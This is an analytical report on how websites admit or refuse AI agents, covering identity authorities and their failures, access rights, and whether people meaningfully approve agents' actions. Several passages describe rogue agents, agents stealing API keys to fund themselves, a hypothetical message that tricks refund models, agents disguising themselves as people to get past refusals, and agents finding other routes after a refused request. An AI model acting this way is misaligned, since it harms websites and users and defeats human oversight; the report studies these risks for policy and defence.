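Small websites lose some control over which agents they admit. All Cloudflare customers can browse its bot directory, and even those on the free plan can set rules for each category of bot (search, training and agents). But the view that lets customers isolate one bot's traffic and copy its ID into a security rule launched as an Enterprise feature. A bakery would probably find it harder than a supermarket to admit one local delivery start-up's agent while blocking others. Lee and Becker describe small sites as making a "Faustian bargain", in which they let AI companies train on their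 pages or risk disappearing from search results.

Small shops can't build a gateway like Walmart's either, so how ready they are for agents may depend on their software supplier. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues looked for a file that tells agents how to buy through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for online shopping. They found it at 28 of the 429 sites where they could check, and 21 of those files pointed to storefronts on a single hosted platform. A shop on that platform gets the connection automatically, but it also inherits the platform's choices about agents.

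### Signing through a hosted service

Defenders of allowlists can argue that someone running a model at home doesn't need to be listed as a separate operator, because they could send its requests through a company that is already on the list. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which developers rent to run their agents, already signs requests for its customers, according to Cloudflare. Goose, one of the first agents whose signatures Cloudflare recognised, is open-source software designed to run locally, Lee reports.

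This would solve the problem for many developers, but the hosting company can see which sites the agent visits and may handle its logins, which defeats one purpose of running a model at home. The company can also refuse customers or close their accounts. Software that anyone can download can't safely include a shared private key, because a rogue agent could copy it. Each user therefore still has to get their own key or go through a server that holds one.

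Hosting could also weaken her legal position, as it might Meta's, because the hosting company's computers would contact the website instead of her own.

Rogue agents can also rent hosted browsers, so a hosting service's signature is a poor reason to admit an agent if the service checks its customers loosely. But requiring documents excludes many of the people the service was supposed to help. AgentCore plans to give each customer a separate key, which would make blocking more precise but somewhat reduce their privacy.

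### Whether local models are riskier

An open-weight model may carry more risk than a large provider's agent, because its user can remove the safeguards and no company monitors it for misuse or can shut it down. Yet the best-documented rogue agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. These incidents show that large providers' agents can go rogue too, but they are not evidence that local agents are safer, because large companies and government institutes investigate their incidents and publish reports, while a rogue agent on a private computer might never be reported.

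Even a large difference in risk would not justify refusing local agents everywhere, because what an agent can do on a page matters at least as much as where it came from. Suppose 2% of visits from local agents are rogue, compared with 0.2% of visits from large providers' agents. The railway can tolerate about 1% where agents buy tickets, so it should refuse local agents there and admit the others. It can tolerate 50% on its timetable page, so it has no reason to exclude either group there. A bank that can tolerate only 0.01% should refuse both.

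### A website's right to choose

Website owners can also argue that they are free to choose their visitors. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue for limiting that freedom. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent, provided the agent identifies itself as authorised and stays within its user's rights. A website could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harm, if the restriction would work, nothing milder would be enough and its drawbacks did not outweigh its benefits. Fraud, server load and privacy would be valid reasons. Protecting a company's competitive position would not, and protecting its advertising might not be either, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

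Refusing every unlisted agent would probably fail this test at a timetable page, where a limit on requests would be enough, but it might well pass at a bank during an outbreak. The case for a website's freedom to refuse agents is strongest when customers can go elsewhere. It is weaker for a dominant marketplace, or when thousands of sites refuse the same newcomer because they share one security company. In the merchant study, 119 sites challenged or refused at least one of the two programs, and a single bot-detection service accounted for 61 of them.

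Pattison and colleagues concede that agents may impose real costs. Platforms have told them that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

### Competition law

US competition law currently offers excluded agents little help. Pattison and colleagues explain that under the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, a company generally has no duty to aid its competitors, and a platform that blocks outside agents would rely on that rule. Courts have sometimes acted against product redesigns that only shut out rivals, as when C.R. Bard changed its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer worked with it. Amazon could answer that its block also protects customers' passwords.

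The Federal Trade Commission might have a case against a company that advertised full access but secretly blocked or slowed agents, because that could mislead customers. This argument would not apply to Amazon, which shows Muse's users a notice. Pattison and colleagues doubt that the commission could on its own create a general right of access.

The remaining option is legislation. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Its full title refers to gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", and Pattison and colleagues describe the draft as very close to their own proposals. A right of access would benefit start-ups only if they could afford whatever authentication came with it.

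### The Personal Agent Protocol

In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced an open standard for connecting personal agents to companies. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* names Walmart, Stripe, Shopify, Genesys, Rocket and Instinct as partners, and *The Alexa Exception* puts the number of partners at 35. An agent starts at the company's website and can ask about stock or returns as a guest. To do more, it needs its user to sign in and give it permission either to read her account or to make changes. The company decides what agents may do and whether they connect through its web pages, a direct software connection or its own agent.

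Guest access could help newcomers considerably, because an unknown agent could do simple tasks without a prior agreement. But an open standard doesn't require anyone to admit agents. Walmart supports the protocol and still decides which agents can use its gateway. Amazon has had a seat since April, alongside Meta, on the council that steers the Universal Commerce Protocol (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026), but it blocked Meta's agent five months later.

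### Who pays under each response

The entries below are judgements from the evidence so far, and assume that websites apply each response widely.

| | Admit only identified agents | Treat a person's agent as that person | Admit agents on anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large providers | Pay for registration, at little cost per visit | Pay least | Lose the advantage of a known name |
| Start-ups and people with local models | Pay most, through refusals and applications | Pay little | Pay for a credential, and lose access if sites reject its issuer |
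| Disabled people | Lose specialised tools that are not on the list | Keep their tools, but answer for the tools' mistakes | Keep their tools if they can get a credential |
| People without papers | Lose access if providers must check documents | Lose access only where accounts require documents | Depend on issuers that accept other proof |
| Websites | Lose sales from agents they never check | Bear losses from fraud spread over many accounts | Bear losses from abuse they cannot trace |

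## What happens when an identity authority fails

Start-ups and people who run local models need someone to vouch for them, and large providers will too once websites stop trusting what agents say about themselves. An identity authority, as used here, is any organisation whose approval gets agents admitted. It could be a public registry, a bot directory such as Cloudflare's, or one of the anchors that approve operators for anonymous credentials. An intruder could make an authority vouch for rogue agents, or the authority could stop working and lock legitimate agents out. No authority for agents yet operates at the proposed scale, but the web already depends on similar organisations that have failed in both ways.

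### DigiNotar's false certificates

When someone opens google.com, her browser asks for a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. In 2011 browsers would generally accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trusted, and one of these was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for government services. The security company that investigated the break-in there reconstructed it in Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012):

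1. On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers.
2. By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through other machines to the signing servers, which had no direct connection to the internet.
3. On 10 July, after eight days of attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate.
4. On 19 July staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working, and it revealed certificates that were missing from the company's records. They cancelled the ones they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem.
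5. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had refused to open Google's site. Chrome made extra checks on Google's own certificates, and it had caught a false one that DigiNotar had missed.

For weeks someone had been using that certificate to pose as Google, probably reading people's traffic and perhaps collecting their passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

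DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware. But once someone had activated a key with a smartcard, an intruder who controlled the server could use the hardware to sign false certificates without removing the key.

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the compromised servers. Nobody could say with confidence which of the company's certificates were genuine. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its honest customers, including lawyers, notaries and ministries, had to get new certificates, which took time. The government certificates stayed valid until 28 September and most of the others until 1 November. The tax administration kept using some after that, with extra precautions.

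*Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or the authorities. An identity authority that has been attacked has a strong reason to keep quiet, because its whole business depends on being trusted.

### A key that Microsoft should have retired

A stolen key can go unnoticed for much longer. In May and June 2023, intruders whom investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged login tokens with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the intruders had got the key. If they took it during a break-in in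 2021, as Microsoft suspects without specific evidence, the theft went undetected for about two years.

The misuse lasted around six weeks. The State Department, a customer, noticed it. The department had paid for a premium service that recorded access to mailboxes, and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Customers without that service could not see those records.

Two mistakes made the theft worse. The key was supposed to work only for personal email accounts, but some of Microsoft's software did not distinguish between keys for personal and business accounts, so the intruders could open both. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand to guard against theft, but stopped that year after a major outage linked to the procedure locked out legitimate users. It had no automatic warning that a key was getting old, and the stolen key was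 still in service after seven years.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 involved no intruder. Its bot-management system uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from software, based on a file of about 60 traits. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot (Cloudflare, 2025).

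That morning, staff changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file began returning duplicate rows, and the file grew past the software's limit of 200 traits. Servers with the newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed and returned error pages. Servers with the older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away people as well. Websites on the older version that didn't use the scores were unaffected, so the outage allows a rare direct comparison of sites that did and didn't rely on bot scores during the same fault. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, also found that requests failed when bot management tried to evaluate them.

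Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, stopped loading too. Cloudflare's customers have to pass it to log in, so most of those who weren't already logged in could not reach the controls for their own websites. A shop owner who wanted to switch off her bot rules may have been unable to.

Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad files alternated. They restored most traffic after about three hours and the rest by late afternoon. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, and ThousandEyes notes that another followed on 5 December.

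### Moltbook and the theft of agents' keys

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the closest case so far involving agents' identities. Each agent had a token that proved its identity. In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a key in the website's code that gave access to the entire database, including 1.5 million tokens. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could have posted as any agent and used the reputation it had built. They could also have edited existing posts to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read them.

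Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz describes no malicious use, but another researcher had found the same flaw independently, so it can't have been very hard to find. The flaw also exposed private messages in which agents had shared keys to OpenAI's services, so the damage extended beyond Moltbook.

In March Meta agreed to buy Moltbook. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which a Meta executive described Moltbook as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Less than six weeks earlier, the registry had exposed the tokens that proved every agent's identity. But the tokens worked only on Moltbook, which limited what a thief could have done with them.

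AI agents have also begun stealing keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign that began on 3 October 2026 and lasted about a month. The agents searched for poorly secured AI applications, stole the keys those applications used to pay for AI models, checked that the keys worked, and used them to pay for more searching. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found criminals had used the same software to steal signing certificates. People directed these agents, so they were not rogue under the definition used here, but a rogue agent could fund itself in the same way. An identity authority's key would be much more valuable to steal.

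### Why an identity gate raises the stakes

A stolen login or rented credential gives a rogue agent one identity, which a website can ban. A stolen issuer key lets the agent create as many identities as it wants for almost nothing, and every website that trusts the issuer will accept them. Bans deter abuse only if they come before the agent has earned back what it spent on an identity, so they won't deter an agent that has the key.

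The remaining remedy is to stop trusting the issuer. Suppose one authority vouches for the agents behind all 10,000 of the railway's legitimate visits each day. If the railway gains $2 from a legitimate visit and loses $200 from a rogue one, as before, it should reject the authority once forged identities bring more than 100 rogue visits a day. Doing so would also turn away every honest agent. Other websites would be making the same calculation that week. If a million agents needed new approval and the remaining authorities could process 50,000 a day, the last agents would wait 20 days.

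Anonymous credentials would make the damage harder to contain. DigiNotar could at least compare certificates with its own records. An issuer that signs tokens blindly has never seen them, so it can't pick out the forgeries. It might notice that websites had received more tokens than it had issued, but it would then have to revoke the key, which would also invalidate every legitimate token signed with it.

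Under Web Bot Auth, providers publish their own keys, so a thief who took one provider's private key could impersonate only that provider. This is an advantage of having no central issuer, though a smaller one if a few providers run most agents.

### Ten authorities

Suppose websites trust ten authorities, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If any one authority can vouch for an agent, rogue agents can get false identities whenever at least one is compromised. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6% a year. If two authorities must vouch for each agent, at least two must be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

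Even 0.4% is somewhat too high, because the two compromises have to overlap in time. If each lasted seven weeks, about the time between DigiNotar's first false certificate and the forum post, the chance of an overlap would be roughly 0.1% a year. If thefts went unnoticed for two years, an overlap would be much more likely.

Requiring two authorities also gives honest agents two ways to be locked out. Suppose each authority is offline 0.1% of the time, again independently:

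| Rule | Authorities that approve each agent | Chance of false identities in a year | Time an honest agent is locked out in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 1 | 9.6% | 9 hours |
| One approval is enough | 2 | 9.6% | half a minute |
| Two approvals needed | 2 | 0.4% | 18 hours |
| Two approvals needed | 3 | 0.4% | a minute and a half |

The last row does well on both counts, but each operator has to get three approvals. OpenAI would have little trouble doing this, but a hobbyist who struggled to get onto one list might have to abandon the project.

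The low figures depend heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose all ten authorities use the same signing software, and there is an additional 1% chance each year of a flaw that lets an intruder into all of them. When one approval is enough, the risk rises only from 9.6% to 10.5%. When two must agree, it rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. The second approval still lowers the risk by about nine percentage points, but most of the 1.4% comes from the shared flaw, and requiring a third or fourth approval would not reduce that part.

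Such correlation is likely because people who know how to attack one authority try others. Fox-IT found a signature in one of the DigiNotar intruder's scripts that had also appeared after a break-in four months earlier at Comodo, another certificate authority. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google linked at least one entity tied to the Microsoft intruders to the group behind a 2011 theft from RSA, whose login codes protected tens of millions of users. In an outbreak, copies of a capable rogue agent might attack all ten authorities in the same week, though this is conjecture.

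Outages can also be correlated. Ten authorities that all relied on Cloudflare could have gone offline together on 18 November, and holding three approvals would not have helped.

### What helped web certificates, and at what cost

After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed public logs of certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them. A website owner can check the logs for certificates she never requested. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec, then a large authority, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Logs can't prevent a false certificate, but if browsers had required logging in 2011, Google could have seen the first false certificate for its site long before the forum post.

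For agents, a log would work only if websites refused credentials that weren't in it and honest operators checked it for credentials issued in their names. Small operators would probably need a service to do this for them. The log would also show competitors which companies ran agents and when they started. It suits anonymous credentials poorly because nobody can connect them to an owner, so operators couldn't recognise any as their own.

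Short lifetimes for certificates and keys limit the damage from unnoticed theft. Web certificates used to last for years, but those issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. This stops a thief from using a stolen certificate for long, but a thief with the authority's key can keep making new ones until the authority replaces that key. If Microsoft had retired its 2016 key on schedule and its systems had stopped accepting it, the tokens forged with it in 2023 would not have worked.

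Shorter-lived credentials make agents more dependent on the authority staying online. Suppose agents renew each credential halfway through its life. With 24-hour credentials, every agent has at least 12 hours left when an outage begins, so a three-hour outage locks nobody out. With one-hour credentials, the same outage locks out every agent within the hour. Frequent changes also have to be automatic, because Microsoft's experience suggests that people put off a manual change that has gone wrong before.

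Authorities can also revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. Browsers could check with DigiNotar whether a certificate was still good, but DigiNotar could revoke only the false certificates it knew about. On 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, it began approving only certificates on a list of known valid ones, which excluded the unknown false ones too. An authority for agents should probably use such a list from the start. These checks reduce privacy because the authority learns who is visiting which site. Fox-IT could count the victims because their browsers had checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar.

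DigiNotar's customers could move to other issuers after it collapsed. Having several issuers did not protect Google, because DigiNotar's servers could issue a certificate to someone impersonating Google whether or not Google was a customer. Website owners can now publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them, but an intruder who controls an authority can ignore the list. Having more issuers therefore makes lock-outs less damaging, but it also makes false identities more likely unless websites require two issuers to agree.

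A website needs a fallback for when its checks are down. Browsers that couldn't reach an authority to check whether a certificate had been revoked usually accepted it. This kept the web working, but it let an attacker get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. During the November outage, Cloudflare reduced the damage by routing some services around the broken system, and it has since planned more switches for turning off faulty features across its network.

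The right fallback for agents depends on what they can do on the page. A timetable page can stay open to them, but a bank should stop them from making transfers until the checks are working again. The choice is harder for ticket sales. In a three-hour outage the railway would get about 1,250 legitimate visits worth $2,500, and 13 rogue visits would cancel that out. If rogue agents learned that the checks were down and made 100 visits, the railway would lose a net $17,500. It could instead ask existing customers to confirm purchases on their registered phones, provided the confirmation system didn't depend on the failed authority. The railway would need to choose its fallback in advance, because in the first hours of an outage it may not know whether the cause is a faulty file or an attack.

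## Whether distrust would slow delegation, and whether slower delegation is safer

If a failed identity check kept agents off the railway's website for an afternoon, customers would buy their own tickets and go back to using agents the next day. If websites refused agents for years, people might hand fewer tasks and decisions to agents. Some would welcome this because they think society is delegating to AI too quickly. But a website can refuse only the agents that visit it, and much of what agents do never involves anyone else's website.

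### Where agents work

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software and data. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of downloads. Downloads measure installations rather than use, and they somewhat overstate the share of software work, which was about 80% on a registry that counts uses.

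Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the service Anthropic sells to developers, and that no other field made up more than a few percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents, and adds that such tools are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

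Many agents also work inside a single organisation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 69 agents in use and found that 52% of their users were the organisation's own employees, 40% were outside customers and 8% were other software. Amazon's bot defences do not affect an agent that repairs its company's code or searches its files.

Direct connections let agents avoid some of the remaining refusals. Registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe published the software behind 45 million of the 78 million downloads Stein counted. They usually build it for their own services, so an agent that uses it has the company's permission. Ynet reports that Gap, Sephora and Best Buy also let Meta's Muse buy from their sites through partnerships, and that Meta would rather resolve businesses' concerns than see them lose the customers who use its agents.

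However, general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over 16 months. Some of these tools only run code, but agents seem to be relying more on the open web.

Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a month, and 100 of them require other companies' websites. If 80% of those websites refuse agents, and half of the affected tasks can move to direct connections, the agents can no longer do 40 tasks, or 4% of the total. At the same rates, a traveller whose 20 tasks all require outside websites would lose eight, or 40%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that refusals would slow personal delegation far more than delegation inside companies.

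### What people are willing to hand over

Most people have not delegated much shopping yet. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make a purchase decision, even for cheap goods such as household supplies, though 31% would let it narrow the choice. In a survey of 1,000 US adults by the payments company NMI, 11% had completed a purchase with AI and 45% would not trust it to buy anything for them. The Paypers reports that 53% had used AI for research in the past month. Younger people are more willing to delegate. In an Ipsos survey cited by Practical Ecommerce, 27% of Generation Z, but only 4% of Generation X, would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval.

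Other surveys have had very different results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in one survey would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. But letting AI buy something, such as more washing powder, concedes less than letting it decide what to buy. Sponsors may also influence the results. Visa found that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI with payments, but 61% did if Visa secured the transaction.

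People's behavior is a better guide than their stated intentions. CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026) reports that 58% of people were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done so. Shops' refusals to serve agents therefore prevent few purchases now, but they could slow the growth of agent shopping considerably. In an Accenture survey described by Chain Store Age, 31% said a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided they had protections such as an instant override. They may never make that first purchase if their usual shops refuse agents.

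None of these surveys covered how people would react to a rogue outbreak. An outbreak might scare people away from agents that websites still admitted, and managers might restrict agents inside their companies, where websites have no control. Distrust among users could therefore slow delegation more than refusals by websites would, though this is conjecture.

### Keeping decisions with people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument for slowing down, which is that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI takes over the work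 and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour.

A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so each company has a reason to delegate more to AI than people collectively would choose, even if nobody wants that outcome. This pressure could weaken if other businesses refuse to deal with AI agents. Suppose a travel agency could cut its costs by 10% by delegating all its bookings. If half the sites it books from refuse agents, it saves only about 5%, and a competitor that keeps people in charge has a better chance of surviving.

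But most of the decisions that worry Kulveit and colleagues, such as whom to hire and where to invest, happen inside organisations. Consumer choice is the main exception. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and someone who compares products herself has some say in what companies make. She gives up little of that influence if her agent buys the exact ticket she chose, and much more if the agent decides where she goes on holiday.

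*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the pressure to delegate would presumably ease even if websites did not refuse agents. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They did not propose that websites refuse agents, and whether this would help is conjecture.

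### Fewer agents for rogue agents to exploit

A rogue agent may find it easier to cheat another agent than to cheat a person, especially if a trick that works once works everywhere. Stein warns that a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Suppose 300 shops let the same model handle refunds, and a rogue agent finds a message that makes the model approve false ones. The rogue agent can cheat all 300 shops with that message. If half of them put staff back in charge of refunds, it can cheat only 150 and would have less money to run copies of itself.

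It would help if shops delegated less to their own agents. Refusing customers' agents would not help, because a shop can do that while its own agent keeps approving refunds. The refund example is hypothetical, and nobody has documented a rogue population living off other agents in this way.

### Time and experience

Slower delegation would give regulators and the public more time to prepare. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly developed "cultural antibodies" against spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they worry that AI will change culture too quickly for this to happen again. Regulators have public support for using the extra time. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults.

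But societies developed those antibodies through experience, and people who rarely use agents get little of it. Suppose the length of task an agent can handle doubles every year. If websites refused agents for three years and then readmitted them, many people would make their first mistakes with agents that could handle tasks eight times as long as before. Anthropic says its models can already handle more independence than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". A long refusal would widen that gap.

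There is some evidence that people learn to supervise agents. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or people who were already good at supervising may have used it more.

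The Rutgers survey is less encouraging. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample, even though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. Regular use seems to raise people's confidence without teaching them much about AI. Experience with weak agents is probably most useful when people notice the agents' mistakes and find out what caused them.

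### Use that moves out of sight

Refusals may also hide delegation instead of reducing it, since some providers would disguise their agents. Suppose 1,000 identified agents visit a group of websites, which then refuse half of them. If 300 of the refused agents come back disguised as people and 200 stay away, the websites would record a 50% fall in agents when the real fall is 20%. Regulators would overestimate how much time they had gained, and the 300 disguised agents would be harder to trace if something went wrong.

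The same could happen inside companies. An employee whose manager bans agents can still install one. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents a detector for such unapproved agents on company machines, but notes that agents running elsewhere leave no footprint on the employee's laptop. Other users would probably move to the few large providers whose agents websites still allowed.

Refusals also make agents harder to monitor, because researchers rely on automated access too. Stein collected his data from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry he chose partly because it readily allows automated requests. He found that the number of published programs that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The work was part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England, which wanted early signs of how agents might affect the financial system. If both sites had refused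 automated visitors, the Bank would have had less warning.

### Whether people read what they approve

One compromise is to let agents do the work but have a person approve each step. This keeps people in control only if they pay attention, and decades of computer security research give reason to doubt that they will. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies showing that few people read or understand the permissions an app requests when they install it, and that people tend to accept consent notices that look familiar.

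Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on how people approve agents' actions. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

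Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly at it. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But ordinary users behave similarly. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, and 62% have at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. They look harder at the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them, though many of these rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

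Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

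Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on everyday tasks. Each of 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

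| How the agent got permission | Requests per person | Approval rate when asked about excessive actions | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Fewer requests did not make people more careful, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control. The study was small, no real money was at stake, and later recruits all went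 into the group that set rules.

People refused far more often in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, but the gap may be partly because a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than a computer command. Describing requests clearly probably matters more than keeping their number small. If the 17% and 5% rates applied to the railway's customers, most bad purchases would go through whether the request came early or after dozens of others. Customers would stop 17 of 100 in the first case and five in the second.

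This weakens the case for using a customer's phone to confirm purchases. An approval shows that someone with the phone tapped a button, but not that the customer considered the purchase. A rogue agent with her password might get a request approved by sending it while her own agent is booking a trip.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. This would produce far fewer requests than requiring approval for every action. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible to the Anthropic model that judged them. An agent that needed approval only for those would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. Much of the data came from software work, so the share is probably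 higher in shopping.

The railway would have to look at the combined effect of an agent's actions. If it asked for confirmation only above $100, an agent could spend $3,600 on 40 tickets at $90 each without asking anyone. The railway could set a daily limit and show the customer the total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the related point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents often look for another way to finish a task, so refusing one request may not stop them.

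The worry about gradual disempowerment supports checks of this kind better than it supports blanket refusal. Requiring a person to decide whether to hire someone or sign a contract keeps a consequential decision in human hands, provided she considers the decision before approving it. Having her look up train times herself adds clerical work without giving her more influence over society. The worry about exploitation likewise supports checks on refunds, payments and new accounts. If registering a company required a person to appear before an official, people would rarely notice the burden, but a rogue agent would need human help to register one.

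The only argument here for refusing agents everywhere is that a general delay gives institutions time, whatever the agents were doing. This helps only if institutions use the time and agents don't simply operate covertly instead. Checks matched to the stakes leave less reason to hide, because an agent can read pages openly and needs a person involved only for serious actions. These checks also let people gain experience where mistakes do little harm, and they leave monitoring agents free to read public pages.

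Checks on AI agents might not slow delegation at all. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that the few people comfortable with autonomous payments mostly accepted them for routine or cheap purchases, or under strict preset limits. PYMNTS (2026) reports that trust rises when users can approve actions in advance, reverse them or call in a person. If websites offered these protections, people who now refuse to let an agent buy anything might start with groceries and later delegate more. People who mainly want safer payments would welcome that result, but those who want people to keep making their own decisions would have reason to worry.
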